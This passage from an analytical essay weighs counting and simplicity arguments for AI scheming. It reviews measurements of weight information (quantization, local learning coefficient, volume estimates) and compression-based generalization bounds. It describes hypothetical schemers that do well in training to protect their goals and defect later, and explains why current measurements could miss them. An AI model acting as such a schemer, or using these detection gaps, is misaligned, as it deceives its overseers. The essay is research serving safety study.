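| All the schemers together | 30, with the other 20 free | 2⁻³⁰ | 1,048,576 |

The aligned program is 1,024 times as likely as any particular schemer, but the schemers as a class are 1,024 times as likely as the aligned program. The 20 bits that specify a schemer's goal act like padding, because the program is a schemer whatever values those bits take.

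This is why Hubinger thinks the memorization parody fails while his own argument holds. Memorizers also have bits that can take any value, but the part they all share is long, at 200 bits against 100 for the general program. The part schemers share is shorter, at 30 bits against 40. These numbers are invented, and Hubinger doesn't offer measured ones. His conclusion depends entirely on the shared part being shorter for schemers, which he acknowledges someone could dispute.

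The example also shows how the shortcut in Hubinger's talk, comparing only the simplest member of each class, can mislead. The simplest aligned program has 40 bits and the simplest schemer has 50, so the shortcut favors the aligned program even though the schemers are far more probable as a group.

A theorem in *Sets Have Simple Members* (Epstein and Levin, 2011) suggests that this should be unusual. Epstein and Levin consider a prior that gives each string x a probability of about 2⁻ᴷ⁽ˣ⁾, where K is Kolmogorov complexity. They prove that the total probability of a set is close to the probability of its simplest member, unless the set is "exotic", meaning that it contains a lot of information about which computer programs eventually stop. They argue that there is no way to generate an exotic set. A general-purpose language tends to have a short name for at least one member of any large, ordinary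 set. In a list of a million goals, for example, we can ask for "the first one" without spelling out all 20 bits. I ruled this out in my numbers by assigning exactly 20 bits to every goal.

"Close" leaves some room, though. *On the Conditional Complexity of Sets of Strings* (2019) gives an explicit version of the bound. If a set has probability 2⁻ⁿ, its simplest member has a complexity of at most

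n + 2K(n) + a term for exotic sets + a constant that depends on the machine

For the schemers, n is 30. Writing 30 takes five binary digits, so 2K(n) is probably ten bits or more, which is as large as the gap between the schemers and the aligned program. The theorem therefore supports the shortcut when classes differ by thousands of bits, but it can't be used to determine which class is favored when they differ by ten.

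The two methods also suggest different schemers. Carlsmith points out that if training selects very strongly for simplicity, we should expect a schemer with the simplest possible long-term goal, whatever the training was about. He imagines a model trained to collect gold coins that ends up wanting to maximize hydrogen. He is skeptical of such predictions, and most stories about schemers give them a goal with some connection to their training. Counting doesn't predict such a connection either, since it leads us to expect a more or less arbitrary goal out of the million.

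### Do all of those goals lead to scheming?

The 1,024-to-1 result assumes that each of the 2²⁰ goals would make a model scheme. Some probably wouldn't. A model with modest aims may have little to gain from power, and a model that cares only about the next week may not expect an opportunity in time. If 1% of the goals lead to scheming, the schemers' lead falls to about 10 to 1. If one in 1,024 does, the lead disappears. A condition that only one goal in 1,024 satisfies has the same effect as adding ten bits to what schemers have in common.

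The million goals depend on some of the same conditions, however, so they are not independent chances of producing a schemer. Carlsmith lists several things that must be true for scheming to serve a model's goal. In the standard story, for example, a model does well in training so that training won't change its goal. If training keeps changing the goal anyway, almost no goal gives a model that reason to scheme. Suppose there is a 50% chance that scheming serves a model's goal at all. Then the probability of a schemer is at most about 50%, whether there are a thousand suitable goals or a trillion.

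The count of non-schemers may also be too small. One commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* pointed out that Hubinger allows for only one goal that earns top marks without scheming. A model could instead want any of the many things in its world model that correlate very closely with reward. It would then be imperfectly aligned, but not a schemer. If there are 1,024 such goals at 40 bits each, their combined probability is 2⁻³⁰, the same as that of the schemers. Hubinger agreed and said he had chosen the simplest formal version of the argument. He wanted to show that a counting argument can be sound and still predict that networks generalize. His example shows this, which is a much weaker claim than that schemers are likely.

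### Is a fair coin indifferent?

Hubinger says his prior comes from indifference. If a computer reads its program from a tape where each new bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a particular 40-bit program comes up with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, and the preference for short programs follows without anyone building it in. Belrose objects that we can't spread probability equally over infinitely many strings, and that a prior which makes short programs exponentially more likely contains a substantial assumption. Belrose attributes the preference for short programs to the requirement that programs eventually halt.

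I think Hubinger is right about the bits and Belrose is right about the programs. Fair coin tosses give all strings of the same length the same probability. Similarly, a uniform distribution over the points on a ruler gives every centimeter the same probability, even though each single point has probability zero. The preference for short programs comes from the rule that the machine ignores everything in the string after the program. It doesn't come from halting, since the finite version with the "END" marker has the same preference and also works for descriptions that always finish, such as decision trees.

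A distribution can thus be perfectly even over strings and extremely uneven over functions. Belrose and Pope raised this problem about indifference in general, and calling the coin "indifferent" doesn't show that strings are the right thing to be indifferent about. The choice of machine matters too. Hubinger accepts this, and would choose a machine whose prior matches what we know about how well networks generalize. That is sensible, but it makes the argument empirical. Addition could be far simpler than memorizing on two machines, while the gap in simplicity between a schemer and an aligned model differs by ten bits, so that the schemer is simpler on only one of them.

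### Counting weight settings

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, argued in the same comments that the real mistake is counting functions instead of parameterizations (settings of a network's weights). Many settings can compute the same function, as the one-unit network with its curve of equivalent weights showed, and some functions have far more settings than others. A draft of Belrose and Pope's essay had explained the error this way, and Turner thought the published version, which attacks indifference in general, was weaker.

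Hubinger said he would have been much happier with the draft's explanation, because the counting arguments he likes have always been about parameterizations. Turner found this hard to believe, since Hubinger had said in his talk that there is "only one saint", meaning one perfectly aligned model. An enormous number of weight settings would produce the same function. Hubinger replied that he had been explaining the idea at a very high level. On the main question, they agree that it would be right to count real weight settings but that nobody understands the weights well enough to do it.

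Belrose still disagrees with both of them about the measure. Training starts from random weights, and Belrose would weigh each setting by its probability under the distribution those weights are drawn from, instead of treating all settings equally. Since this approach no longer relies on indifference, Belrose wouldn't call it a counting argument, though that may be a matter of terminology. Belrose also sees no reason why arguments about Turing machines, the idealized computers behind Hubinger's strings of bits, should apply to neural networks.

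The padding idea carries over to some extent. Buzaglo and colleagues show that a wide network can imitate a narrow one by copying its neurons and giving each surplus neuron an outgoing weight of zero. The weights going into the surplus neurons then don't affect the output, so they are like the unused bits.

Take a network with 10 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and one output, in which each weight has one of 16 possible values, or 4 bits. It has 1,100 weights, or 4,400 bits. Suppose a network with just 5 hidden neurons computes the right function. The larger network will compute it too if 150 of its weights have the right values, namely the 50 that go into its copies of those 5 neurons and the 100 that come out of the hidden layer. The other 950 can be anything. If we set all the weights at random, the chance of getting this function is therefore at least 2⁻⁶⁰⁰, whereas the chance of any particular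 setting of all the weights is only 2⁻⁴⁴⁰⁰. Buzaglo and colleagues prove that if we keep drawing random weights until a network fits all the training data, that network will usually generalize well, given a number of examples roughly proportional to the 600 bits.

This version needs some weights to be exactly zero, which never happens by chance if weights can take any value in a continuous range. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extend the result to deep ReLU networks with continuous weights. They show that the weight settings in a region around the exact copies of a small network compute almost the same function. With enough training examples, this region outweighs the networks that fit the data and generalize badly. The region is larger if the small network is stable, meaning that slight changes to its weights don't disrupt it. Their guarantee still holds when some training labels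 are wrong and the network has to fit those too, but it gets weaker as the number of wrong labels grows.

So the memorization parody fails when we count weight settings, at least in these idealized networks and provided that some small network can explain the data. Neither result explains why wider networks often do better, because both guarantees weaken somewhat with width. Hubinger suggests that a larger network has room for algorithms that take more computation, so simplicity matters more relative to speed.

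The measure also depends on the architecture, much as the length of a program depends on the machine. For example, suppose two neighboring layers of 1,000 neurons each have to imitate layers of 10. In an ordinary network, about 10,000 of the weights between them must have particular values. If each neuron also has an adjustable scale, setting that one value to zero can switch the neuron off, and the number falls to about 2,100 in Buzaglo and colleagues' bound.

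None of this establishes whether schemers have more weight settings than aligned models, because the theorems are about performance on new examples from the same source as the training data, where a schemer does as well as an aligned model. The weights into a surplus neuron can vary freely because nothing the neuron does reaches the output. But a schemer's planner has to use its goal, so the weights that encode the goal can vary freely only if nearly every setting of them gives the planner a coherent goal. Hubinger's bitstring argument assumes this, since each 20-bit string names a goal. In a real network, most random changes to those weights might produce a model that plans badly and scores worse in training. With the numbers above, schemers no longer have more weight settings than aligned models if fewer than one setting in 1,024 gives a workable long-term goal.

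## How many bits do a network's weights contain?

The bit counts in the arguments for schemers are invented or come from rough estimates. Researchers can measure how many bits a trained network's weights contain, though most of these measurements are upper limits. If someone finds a way to store the weights in a billion bits, they contain at most a billion, but someone else may later find a way to store them in fewer.

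### Paying for precision

A two-part code describes a model first and then uses the model to describe the data:

total length = bits for the model + bits for the data given the model

Suppose a coin lands heads 900 times in 1,000 tosses. Listing the results takes 1,000 bits. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.9 shortens the list to about 469 bits, because each head takes 0.15 bits and each tail 3.3. Stating the probability to the nearest hundredth takes about 7 bits, for a total of 476. Rounding it to 3/4 would take only 2 bits, but the list would then take 574. Adding ten binary digits to the 7-bit probability would add 10 bits to the model and save almost nothing on the list.

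For a neural network, the weights are the model and the training examples are the data. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) show in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that, with n examples, the shortest combined description of model and data specifies the weights just precisely enough to bring the loss per example within about 1/n of the best possible. The weights should therefore be written with more digits when there is more data.

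In 1993, Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp proposed treating each weight as a noisy number. Suppose a weight can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and the network works equally well with any value of that weight between 0.25 and 0.5. That interval is an eighth of the full range, so it takes 3 bits to specify. A weight that must stay within an interval of width 0.002 takes about 10 bits, and a weight whose value doesn't affect how well the network works takes none.

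Their "bits-back" argument explains why the first weight counts as only 3 bits even if the sender transmits an exact 16-bit number. The other 13 bits only pick one of the acceptable values, so the sender can use them to carry 13 bits of an unrelated message. Once the receiver has the weights and the data, they can work out which values were acceptable and read off the extra message. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, apply the same reasoning to a whole region of weight settings. If the region has probability p under the prior, specifying it takes about log₂(1/p) bits.

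In the 1990s, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber made the related proposal that training should look for flat minima, which are large regions of weight settings with similarly low error. Weights in such a region can be specified with fewer digits, and they expected the resulting networks to do better on new data. Scherlis and Belrose consider this tendency fairly robust, though it has counterexamples.

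### The same function can look flat or sharp

The one-unit network from earlier computes (v·w) · max(0, x). Suppose the product v·w must stay within 0.1 of 2, and the code covers values from −102.4 to 102.4 evenly.

| | w = 1, v = 2 | w = 100, v = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Room for w, with v fixed | ±0.05 | ±5 |
| Room for v, with w fixed | ±0.1 | ±0.001 |
| Bits for w | 11 | 4.4 |
| Bits for v | 10 | 16.6 |
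| Total bits | 21 | 21 |

Both settings compute the same function, but v has a hundred times less room to vary in the second. The second setting therefore counts as far sharper on a measure of flatness based on the most sensitive weight. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) raised the general objection that we can make a flat minimum sharp, or a sharp one flat, by changing how we write down the weights, without changing the network's answers on new data.

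The totals in the table agree only because the unit has one incoming and one outgoing weight. If it had ten incoming weights, doubling them and halving the outgoing weight would double the room for error in each incoming weight and halve it in the outgoing one. The same function would take 9 fewer bits to describe. A code that gives longer descriptions to larger weights offsets some of this reduction.

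One way to answer the objection is to measure sensitivity relative to the size of the weights. If the loss is the squared error in vw, its curvature with respect to w is 8 in the first setting and 0.0008 in the second. Multiplying the curvature by w² gives 8 in both settings. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (Petzka, Kamp and colleagues, 2019) proposed a measure that rescaling leaves unchanged, and *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) proves this for rescaling single neurons and whole layers.

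Training also seems to avoid such lopsided settings. In an experiment from *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021), rescaling a network's weights made its sharpness jump, but the sharpness soon fell again as training continued. *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) points out that rescaling distorts the gradient too, so the objection would count equally against training by gradient descent. That comparison is less convincing, because gradient descent does behave differently after rescaling, whereas a measure of a function's complexity should stay the same.

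### How far can we round the weights?

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to a small set of values. A model with 7 billion weights takes

7,000,000,000 × 16 = 1.12 × 10¹¹ bits

at 16 bits per weight, or 14 gigabytes. At 4 bits per weight it takes 2.8 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 3.5 gigabytes. If the smaller version behaves nearly the same, the weights need at most 28 billion bits.

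Most methods divide the weights into groups of about 128 and store a scale and a zero point for each group. With 4 bits, each weight becomes a whole number from 0 to 15. If the scale is 0.1 and the zero point is 8, a weight of 0.337 becomes 11, which the computer reads back as 0.1 × (11 − 8) = 0.3. The scales and zero points also take space, so "2-bit" storage uses about 2.14 bits per weight. Better methods round the weights in stages, adjusting those not yet rounded to compensate for the errors so far.

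*BitShare* (Ren, Paria and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that gives more digits to the more sensitive weights in each group. It measures perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss, in Meta's Llama models. A perplexity of 5 means the model's prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word) is as uncertain as a choice among five equally likely tokens. The last column below comes from a simpler version of the method.

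| Model | Perplexity at 16 bits | At 3.16 bits | At 2.16 bits | Bits per weight at which perplexity doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 5.92 | 10.11 | 2.02 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4.88 | 5.21 | 6.70 | 1.72 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.32 | 3.63 | 4.71 | 1.61 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.75 | 6.85 | 13.29 | 2.30 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.85 | 4.58 | 9.45 | 2.91 |

These formats lose almost nothing at 4 bits per weight. The models break down quickly below 2 bits, and Llama-2-7B's perplexity reaches ten times its original value at 1.36 bits.

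The Llama-3 models suffer more from rounding than Llama-2 models of similar size. They also trained on more text, at about 2,000 tokens per weight for the 8-billion-parameter version. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small language models and fitted a formula for how much rounding raises the loss:

increase in loss = C · (Dᵃ / Nᵇ) · e^(−P/γ)

Here D is the number of training tokens, N is the number of weights, P is the number of bits per weight after rounding, and the other letters are fitted constants. Since a and b are similar, the damage depends roughly on the number of tokens per weight. Kumar and colleagues suggest that longer training packs more information into the weights, so rounding destroys more of it. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reports that damage grows as the number of tokens to the power 0.53, so ten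 times as much text causes about 3.4 times the damage. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) reports that damage also grows with the amount of text when the network is trained with 4-bit rounding.

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) dispute this explanation in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*. They followed open models of up to 32 billion parameters through as many as 15 trillion tokens of training. For the model SmolLM3, the damage from rounding rose early on, then stayed roughly level for trillions of tokens. It rose sharply only when the developers began reducing the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. In the researchers' own experiments with a 160-million-parameter model, runs of very different lengths ended with similar damage once the learning rate had come down. They conclude that the earlier studies had mostly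 measured the effect of the learning rate schedule.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that training runs with larger learning rates could reach a similar loss and degrade less when their weights were rounded. Averaging the weights from several points in training also helped. The number of bits therefore depends partly on how the network was trained, as well as on what it learned, which makes it harder to infer a network's complexity from how well it tolerates rounding.

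### How much can the weights store?

Storage experiments give a lower bound on how many bits a network's weights can hold. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on random strings of 64 tokens. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048 and so carried 11 bits, for a total of 704 bits per string. Random strings have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them. To measure memorization, Morris and colleagues calculated how many bits were needed to encode the strings with the trained model's help and subtracted this from the original total. As they added strings, the number of memorized bits rose and then levelled off.

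One model with 6.86 million parameters stored at most about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 strings. Usually, no code could describe that model's weights in much less than 25 million bits, because the short description could then be used to compress random data. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers doubled the size of the file but raised the models' average storage only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

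Other tests give different rates. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured about 2 bits per parameter for facts in made-up biographies. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarizes the two results as a range of 2 to 4 bits. But *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.78 bits per parameter for a small transformer that had to memorize random labels. According to *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), models in Allen-Zhu and Li's tests stored about half as much when they saw each fact 100 times rather than 1,000.

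At 3.6 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold about 25 billion random bits, close to the 28 billion bits its weights take up when stored at 4 bits each. A model trained on ordinary text may contain far less information, because instead of memorizing each example it can learn patterns that take fewer bits to store.

### Measuring the room around a trained network

Rounding to a fixed grid uses only some of the freedom in the weights. In the one-unit network, for instance, every point on the curve vw = 2 is equally good. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, takes this freedom into account. Let θ* be the weights of a trained network, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε higher. For small ε,

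V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

apart from a factor that varies slowly. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. Each time we halve the allowed increase in loss, the volume shrinks by a factor of 2^λ, so it takes λ more bits to specify the weights. A lower λ therefore means a simpler solution in this sense.

In Filan's interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet gives an easy case. If the loss near a minimum is a sum of squares of ten weights, λ is 10/2 = 5. If two of the weights don't affect the loss, only eight squares remain and λ is 4. The one-unit network has two weights, but moving along the curve doesn't change the loss, so λ is 1/2. λ is the same at (1, 2) and at (100, 0.02), because rescaling can change the constant c but not the exponent. The objection about rescaling therefore doesn't apply to the local learning coefficient.

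Urdshals and colleagues prove that some two-part code for n examples is about λ · log n bits longer than the code we could use if we knew the true source of the data. When every weight matters independently, λ is half the number of weights. With 1,000 such weights and a million examples, the code would be about 500 × 20 = 10,000 bits longer. If λ were 100, it would be about 2,000 bits longer. The theorem assumes that the examples are independent and that some setting of the weights matches the true source exactly.

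They also give a less formal argument about rounding. If d is the number of weights, the number of bits needed per weight should be roughly

(λ / d) · log₂(1/ε)

To test the connection, they used Pythia, a family of open language models with saved copies from many points in training. They rounded the weights of models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters to fewer and fewer distinct values, until the loss had risen by 0.5, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.65. They estimated λ separately by making random changes to the weights near θ* and measuring the average rise in loss. Over a large part of training, the number of values needed to stay within that loss limit rose almost linearly with the estimated λ (R² was at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit).

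The match is close, but it is weaker evidence than the figure suggests. Urdshals and colleagues left some copies out of the fits. They also plotted the number of values, while the formula predicts a straight line for its logarithm. Most importantly, both quantities generally rise during training, so either would correlate with almost anything else that rises steadily. Pythia's learning rate was also falling over much of the same period. According to Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues, that would itself make the models harder to round.

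The estimates of λ are also implausibly small, in the hundreds even for models with billions of weights. With λ = 500 and ε = 0.5, the formula gives 500 bits for the entire network, whereas one bit per weight would be 6.9 billion bits for the largest model. The formula omits a constant and holds only for very small ε, but Urdshals and colleagues also list unrealistic values among the problems with current estimates. For now, the estimates are more useful for comparing stages of one training run than for counting bits.

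Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume itself. Starting from the trained weights, they move in a random direction until the network's predictions have changed by a set amount, usually 0.01 nats of KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are). They repeat this in many directions and combine the distances into a volume, giving more weight to settings that are more likely at the start of training. This gives an estimate of the probability that randomly chosen starting weights would already behave like the trained network.

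For the 31-million-parameter Pythia model, the probability is about 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸), which corresponds to 1.2 billion bits. This is a loose upper limit, since storing the same weights at 16 bits each takes about half a billion bits. The method misses volume because a few long directions account for nearly all of it, and random sampling rarely finds the longest ones. With 31 million dimensions, a direction that extends 0.1% farther contributes about 10^13,000 times as much volume. Scherlis and Belrose improve the estimate by sampling the flatter directions more often, but they don't know how close the result is to the true value.

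Scherlis and Belrose also compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters each. They trained one normally and "poisoned" the other by rewarding it for doing badly on a separate set of images. By the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller volume, so it needed more bits. The difference was visible even on ordinary training images, where the two networks behaved alike. Scherlis and Belrose hope such methods will eventually help detect scheming.

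### Could these measurements pick out a schemer?

Like a schemer, a poisoned classifier does well on the training data and badly elsewhere. But the classifier has to learn many wrong answers, which may take many bits, whereas Carlsmith estimates that a schemer's simpler goal saves at most about 50 bits.

None of the methods comes close to detecting such a small difference. In the Pythia model, making the tolerance ten times stricter adds about 50 million bits to the estimated description. Changing the tolerance by two parts in a million would shift the estimate by 50 bits. We also cannot compare two networks by subtracting their upper limits. If one needs at most 1.2 billion bits and the other at most 1.1 billion, the first may still be simpler.

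The world model cancels out in Hubinger's comparison, but two networks from separate training runs won't have identical world models, and the difference could easily be much larger than 50 bits. Researchers can keep most of the network the same by starting from one trained model and adding a small set of new weights, called an adapter. This reduces the difference, but even a small adapter can store far more than 50 bits. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026), adapters for the model Qwen2.5-1.5B stored up to 2 bits per added weight, and the true capacity may be higher. At that rate, an adapter with 10,000 weights could store 20,000 bits.

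Another problem is that the tolerance applies to average behavior. Suppose a model would defect on one token in a million, and removing that tendency would raise the loss on those tokens by 10. The average loss would rise by 0.00001, far below the 0.5 that Urdshals and colleagues allowed. We could round the weights until the tendency disappeared and still count the result as the same model.

Rounding a model's weights can change it in ways that average scores don't show. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) reports that perplexity and accuracy miss some changes in behavior after compression. In *Saying, Not Knowing*, heavily rounded small models could still write rare words but could no longer define them. Allen-Zhu and Li filled models with facts and found that rounding the weights to 4 bits reduced what they stored from 2 bits per parameter to about 0.7,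 although 4-bit rounding barely affects the loss of most language models.

Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, report an even larger gap. They trained 25-million-parameter models whose main weights could take only three values. By their measure, these models kept 9% of the factual capacity of the 16-bit versions, while perplexity was only 1.58 times as high. But the models forgot less than the 9% suggests. In the models whose capacity had collapsed, the extra loss came entirely from badly wrong predictions of people's birth months, which even the 16-bit models could only guess. Predictions of names, birth days and birth years were about as good as in the 16-bit models.

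A stricter tolerance wouldn't exclude schemers if the test data never leads them to defect, because their KL divergence from an aligned model on that data could be zero. The region that Scherlis and Belrose measure around an aligned model could then also contain schemers, as long as the networks on the straight line between them and the aligned model behave similarly.

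## What do compression bounds on generalization show?

A compression bound is a guarantee that if a network's description is short compared with the number of training examples, the network's error on new examples from the same source is probably close to its training error. Such a bound doesn't establish that training works by finding the shortest description, which some arguments for schemers assume.

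### Why a short description limits the error

Suppose we fix a classifier in advance and test it on n examples drawn independently from one source. Its true error is the share of all data from that source that it gets wrong. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its error on the sample is more than t below its true error is at most e^(−2nt²). With 1,000 examples, the sample error has less than a 1% chance of being more than five percentage points below the true error.

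Training picks a classifier after seeing the examples, and with so many candidates some will fit the sample by luck. We can allow for this by dividing up the total risk of being misled, δ, before we see the data. We choose a code in which no codeword is the beginning of another, and give a candidate with an L-bit codeword a share of δ · 2⁻ᴸ. The shares add up to at most δ. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to each candidate's share and solving for t gives a guarantee that holds, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all the candidates at once:

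true error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

Here L is the length of the network's description in bits, n is the number of independent examples, and δ is the chance that the sample was so unrepresentative that the guarantee fails. The factor ln 2 converts bits to natural logarithms. Setting δ to 0.05 adds only about 3 to the numerator.

With a million bits and 100 million examples, the added term is

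√((693,147 + 3) / 200,000,000) ≈ 0.059

A network that gets 2% of its training examples wrong therefore has a true error of at most about 7.9%. Carlsmith's limit on what a schemer could save with a shorter pointer to its goal is 50 bits. Another 50 bits would raise the bound by about 0.00015 percentage points, so the guarantees for the schemer and the aligned model would be almost identical.

The same inequality shows that memorizing takes many bits. Suppose a network learns a million yes-or-no labels chosen by coin toss. Its training error is zero, but it will get half of any new labels wrong, so the added term must be at least 0.5. That requires at least about 720,000 bits, whichever code we chose beforehand, unless the sample is among the 5% for which the bound can fail. This supports the earlier answer to Belrose and Pope's parody, but the argument doesn't apply to schemers, because they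 do as well as aligned models on new data from the training source.

PAC-Bayes bounds are the general form ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"). They apply to a distribution Q over networks, the posterior, which may depend on the data in any way. They compare it with a prior P that we fix before seeing the data. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, compare several versions. The classic one is

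true error of Q ≤ training error of Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln((2 + √(2n))/δ)) / (2n))

where both errors are averages over networks drawn from Q. The divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q/P) over the same networks, and it takes the place of L ln 2. If Q consists of a single network with prior probability 2⁻ᴸ, the divergence is exactly L ln 2. If Q instead follows the prior within a region of good weight settings, we pay only for specifying the region, as in the bits-back argument, so a large region gives a better bound than a small one.

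Lamb and colleagues use a sharper version of the bound that helps most when the training error is low. For a model that compresses to a million bits and makes no errors on 100 million training examples, it limits the true error to about 0.7% instead of 5.9%. Adding or removing fifty bits still makes almost no difference to that limit.

### How the bounds became informative

Researchers call a bound on error vacuous if it is no lower than the error rate of random guessing. The obvious way to describe a network, listing every weight, gives vacuous bounds. For example, 100 million weights at 16 bits each take 1.6 billion bits. With a million training examples, the added term is about 23.5, so the bound guarantees only that the error is below 2,350%.

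*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) traces how researchers overcame this. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy searched for a posterior that minimized the bound, and obtained an informative bound for a neural network. Wenda Zhou and colleagues then applied ordinary compression methods to image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled pictures. Their paper, *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018), calls the resulting bounds "far from tight" and estimates that a sharp bound would require compressing the network to about 30 kibibytes, roughly a tenth of the size they had reached. In 2022, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues developed a better compression method and guaranteed an error of at most 40.9% on ImageNet.

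Language models raised two further problems. First, these bounds need errors within a fixed range, but a model's loss on a token has no upper limit. Researchers therefore mix a small amount of random guessing into the model's predictions, so that every token's probability stays above a fixed minimum. Second, the tokens in a document depend on one another, so only whole documents count as independent examples. Modern models have hundreds of times more weights than training documents. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), Lotfi and colleagues obtained informative bounds by extreme compression, but the compressed models wrote ungrammatical text.

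In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) counted tokens as data points instead. They obtained informative bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, stored at 2 to 4 bits per weight, using a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. At 2 bits per weight, the model's 70 billion weights take up 140 billion bits, or about one bit for every nine tokens.

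Counting tokens makes the guarantee narrower. Suppose a training document contains the words "The meeting will take place on". The guarantee covers how well the model would predict the next word if we drew it again after the same beginning, but it doesn't cover documents with other beginnings. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the guarantee is still informative because many different words can follow most beginnings. They also estimated the quantity that the guarantee limits for several GPT-2 models, and found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks.

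### Recent bounds for language models

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the token-level bound by accounting for how much the loss varies from token to token. They tested it on Pythia models after each had seen about 20 tokens per weight, and rounded the weights to 4 bits. For a typical case with 3 bits per weight, they estimate that the bound adds about 1.8 nats per token to a training loss of about 2. The guaranteed perplexity is then about 45, compared with 7 on the training data and 50,000 for random guessing. In practice the gap between training and test loss is very small when models see each token about once, so even this bound is loose.

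A description of a model can also leave out its weights. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts the features a learned dictionary uses to describe a model's internal activity. The count for GPT-2 Small is about 24,000. The resulting bound is informative with 200,000 calibration examples but vacuous with 32,000.

The tightest bounds come from fine-tuning, because the original model is fixed beforehand and only the changes to it need describing. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) fine-tuned the model Qwen3.5-4B on tasks with automatically checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. They trained an ordinary adapter by reinforcement learning. They then trained a much smaller adapter, with 3,984 adjustable numbers, to imitate the first one token by token, and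 rounded each number to one of five values. The small adapter kept 84 to 97% of the first one's performance, and its description was on average almost 15,000 times shorter.

Lamb and colleagues fine-tuned five models that judge whether another model's answers are safe. Their smallest adapters have between one and four adjustable numbers per layer, and all layers share one scale for rounding. The smallest adapter for an 8-billion-parameter judge takes about 80 bits. They compared these adapters with ordinary ones on four datasets, the largest being BeaverTails.

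| Source | Model and description | Examples | Measured result | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finzi and colleagues | Typical language model, 3 bits per weight | 20 tokens per weight | Training loss of about 2 nats per token | At most about 3.8 nats (guessing: 11) |
| *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* | GPT-2 Small, dictionary features | 200,000 | Loss of 7.37 bits | At most 14.84 bits (guessing: 15.62) |
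| *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* | Gemma-2B, dictionary features | 200,000 | Loss of 6.43 bits | At most 13.60 bits (guessing: 17.97) |
| Zhu and colleagues | Changes to Qwen3.5-4B, 3,426 to 7,987 bits | 440,000 to 2.5 million prompts | Accuracy 15 to 62 points above the original model's | At most 6 to 11 points below the measured accuracy |
| Lamb and colleagues | Smallest adapters for judges, up to about 600 bits | 300,567 | Test error of 16 to 21% | At most 17 to 23% |
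| Lamb and colleagues | Ordinary adapters for the same judges, 0.8 to 28 million bits | 300,567 | Test error of 14 to 15% | Vacuous |

Fifty bits can matter in the smallest of these problems. Lamb and colleagues' smallest dataset has 792 examples. With an 80-bit adapter, the simple formula adds about 0.19 to the bound on the error, and 50 more bits would raise that to 0.24. But a higher bound doesn't mean that the error is higher or that training is less likely to choose that adapter.

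### What the bounds say about training

The bounds make no assumption about how training works. They would hold even for a procedure that searched for the longest available description, though they would then be very loose. Zhu and colleagues used this freedom to design a pipeline that produces short descriptions. They let a large adapter find good solutions, trained a small adapter to imitate it, and described only the small one. When they instead trained the small adapter directly by reinforcement learning, the guaranteed accuracy was 15% lower on average.

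The ordinary adapters in Lamb and colleagues' experiment are evidence against the idea that training finds the shortest description, at least under their code. These adapters had the lowest test errors but the longest descriptions, at 800,000 bits or more on BeaverTails. Writing out all the safe-or-unsafe labels in that dataset would take only 300,567 bits, so even a perfect fit couldn't save as many bits as the adapter's description adds. A learner that minimized the combined length of model and data would therefore never choose such an adapter. It would do better with one of the small adapters. An ordinary adapter of the same rank (a limit on how complicated each layer's change can be) could have represented the same changes as the small one.

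Every measured code length is an upper limit, so the ordinary adapters may have much shorter descriptions that nobody has found. But if we rely on that possibility, we can't use the measured lengths to show that training prefers short descriptions either.

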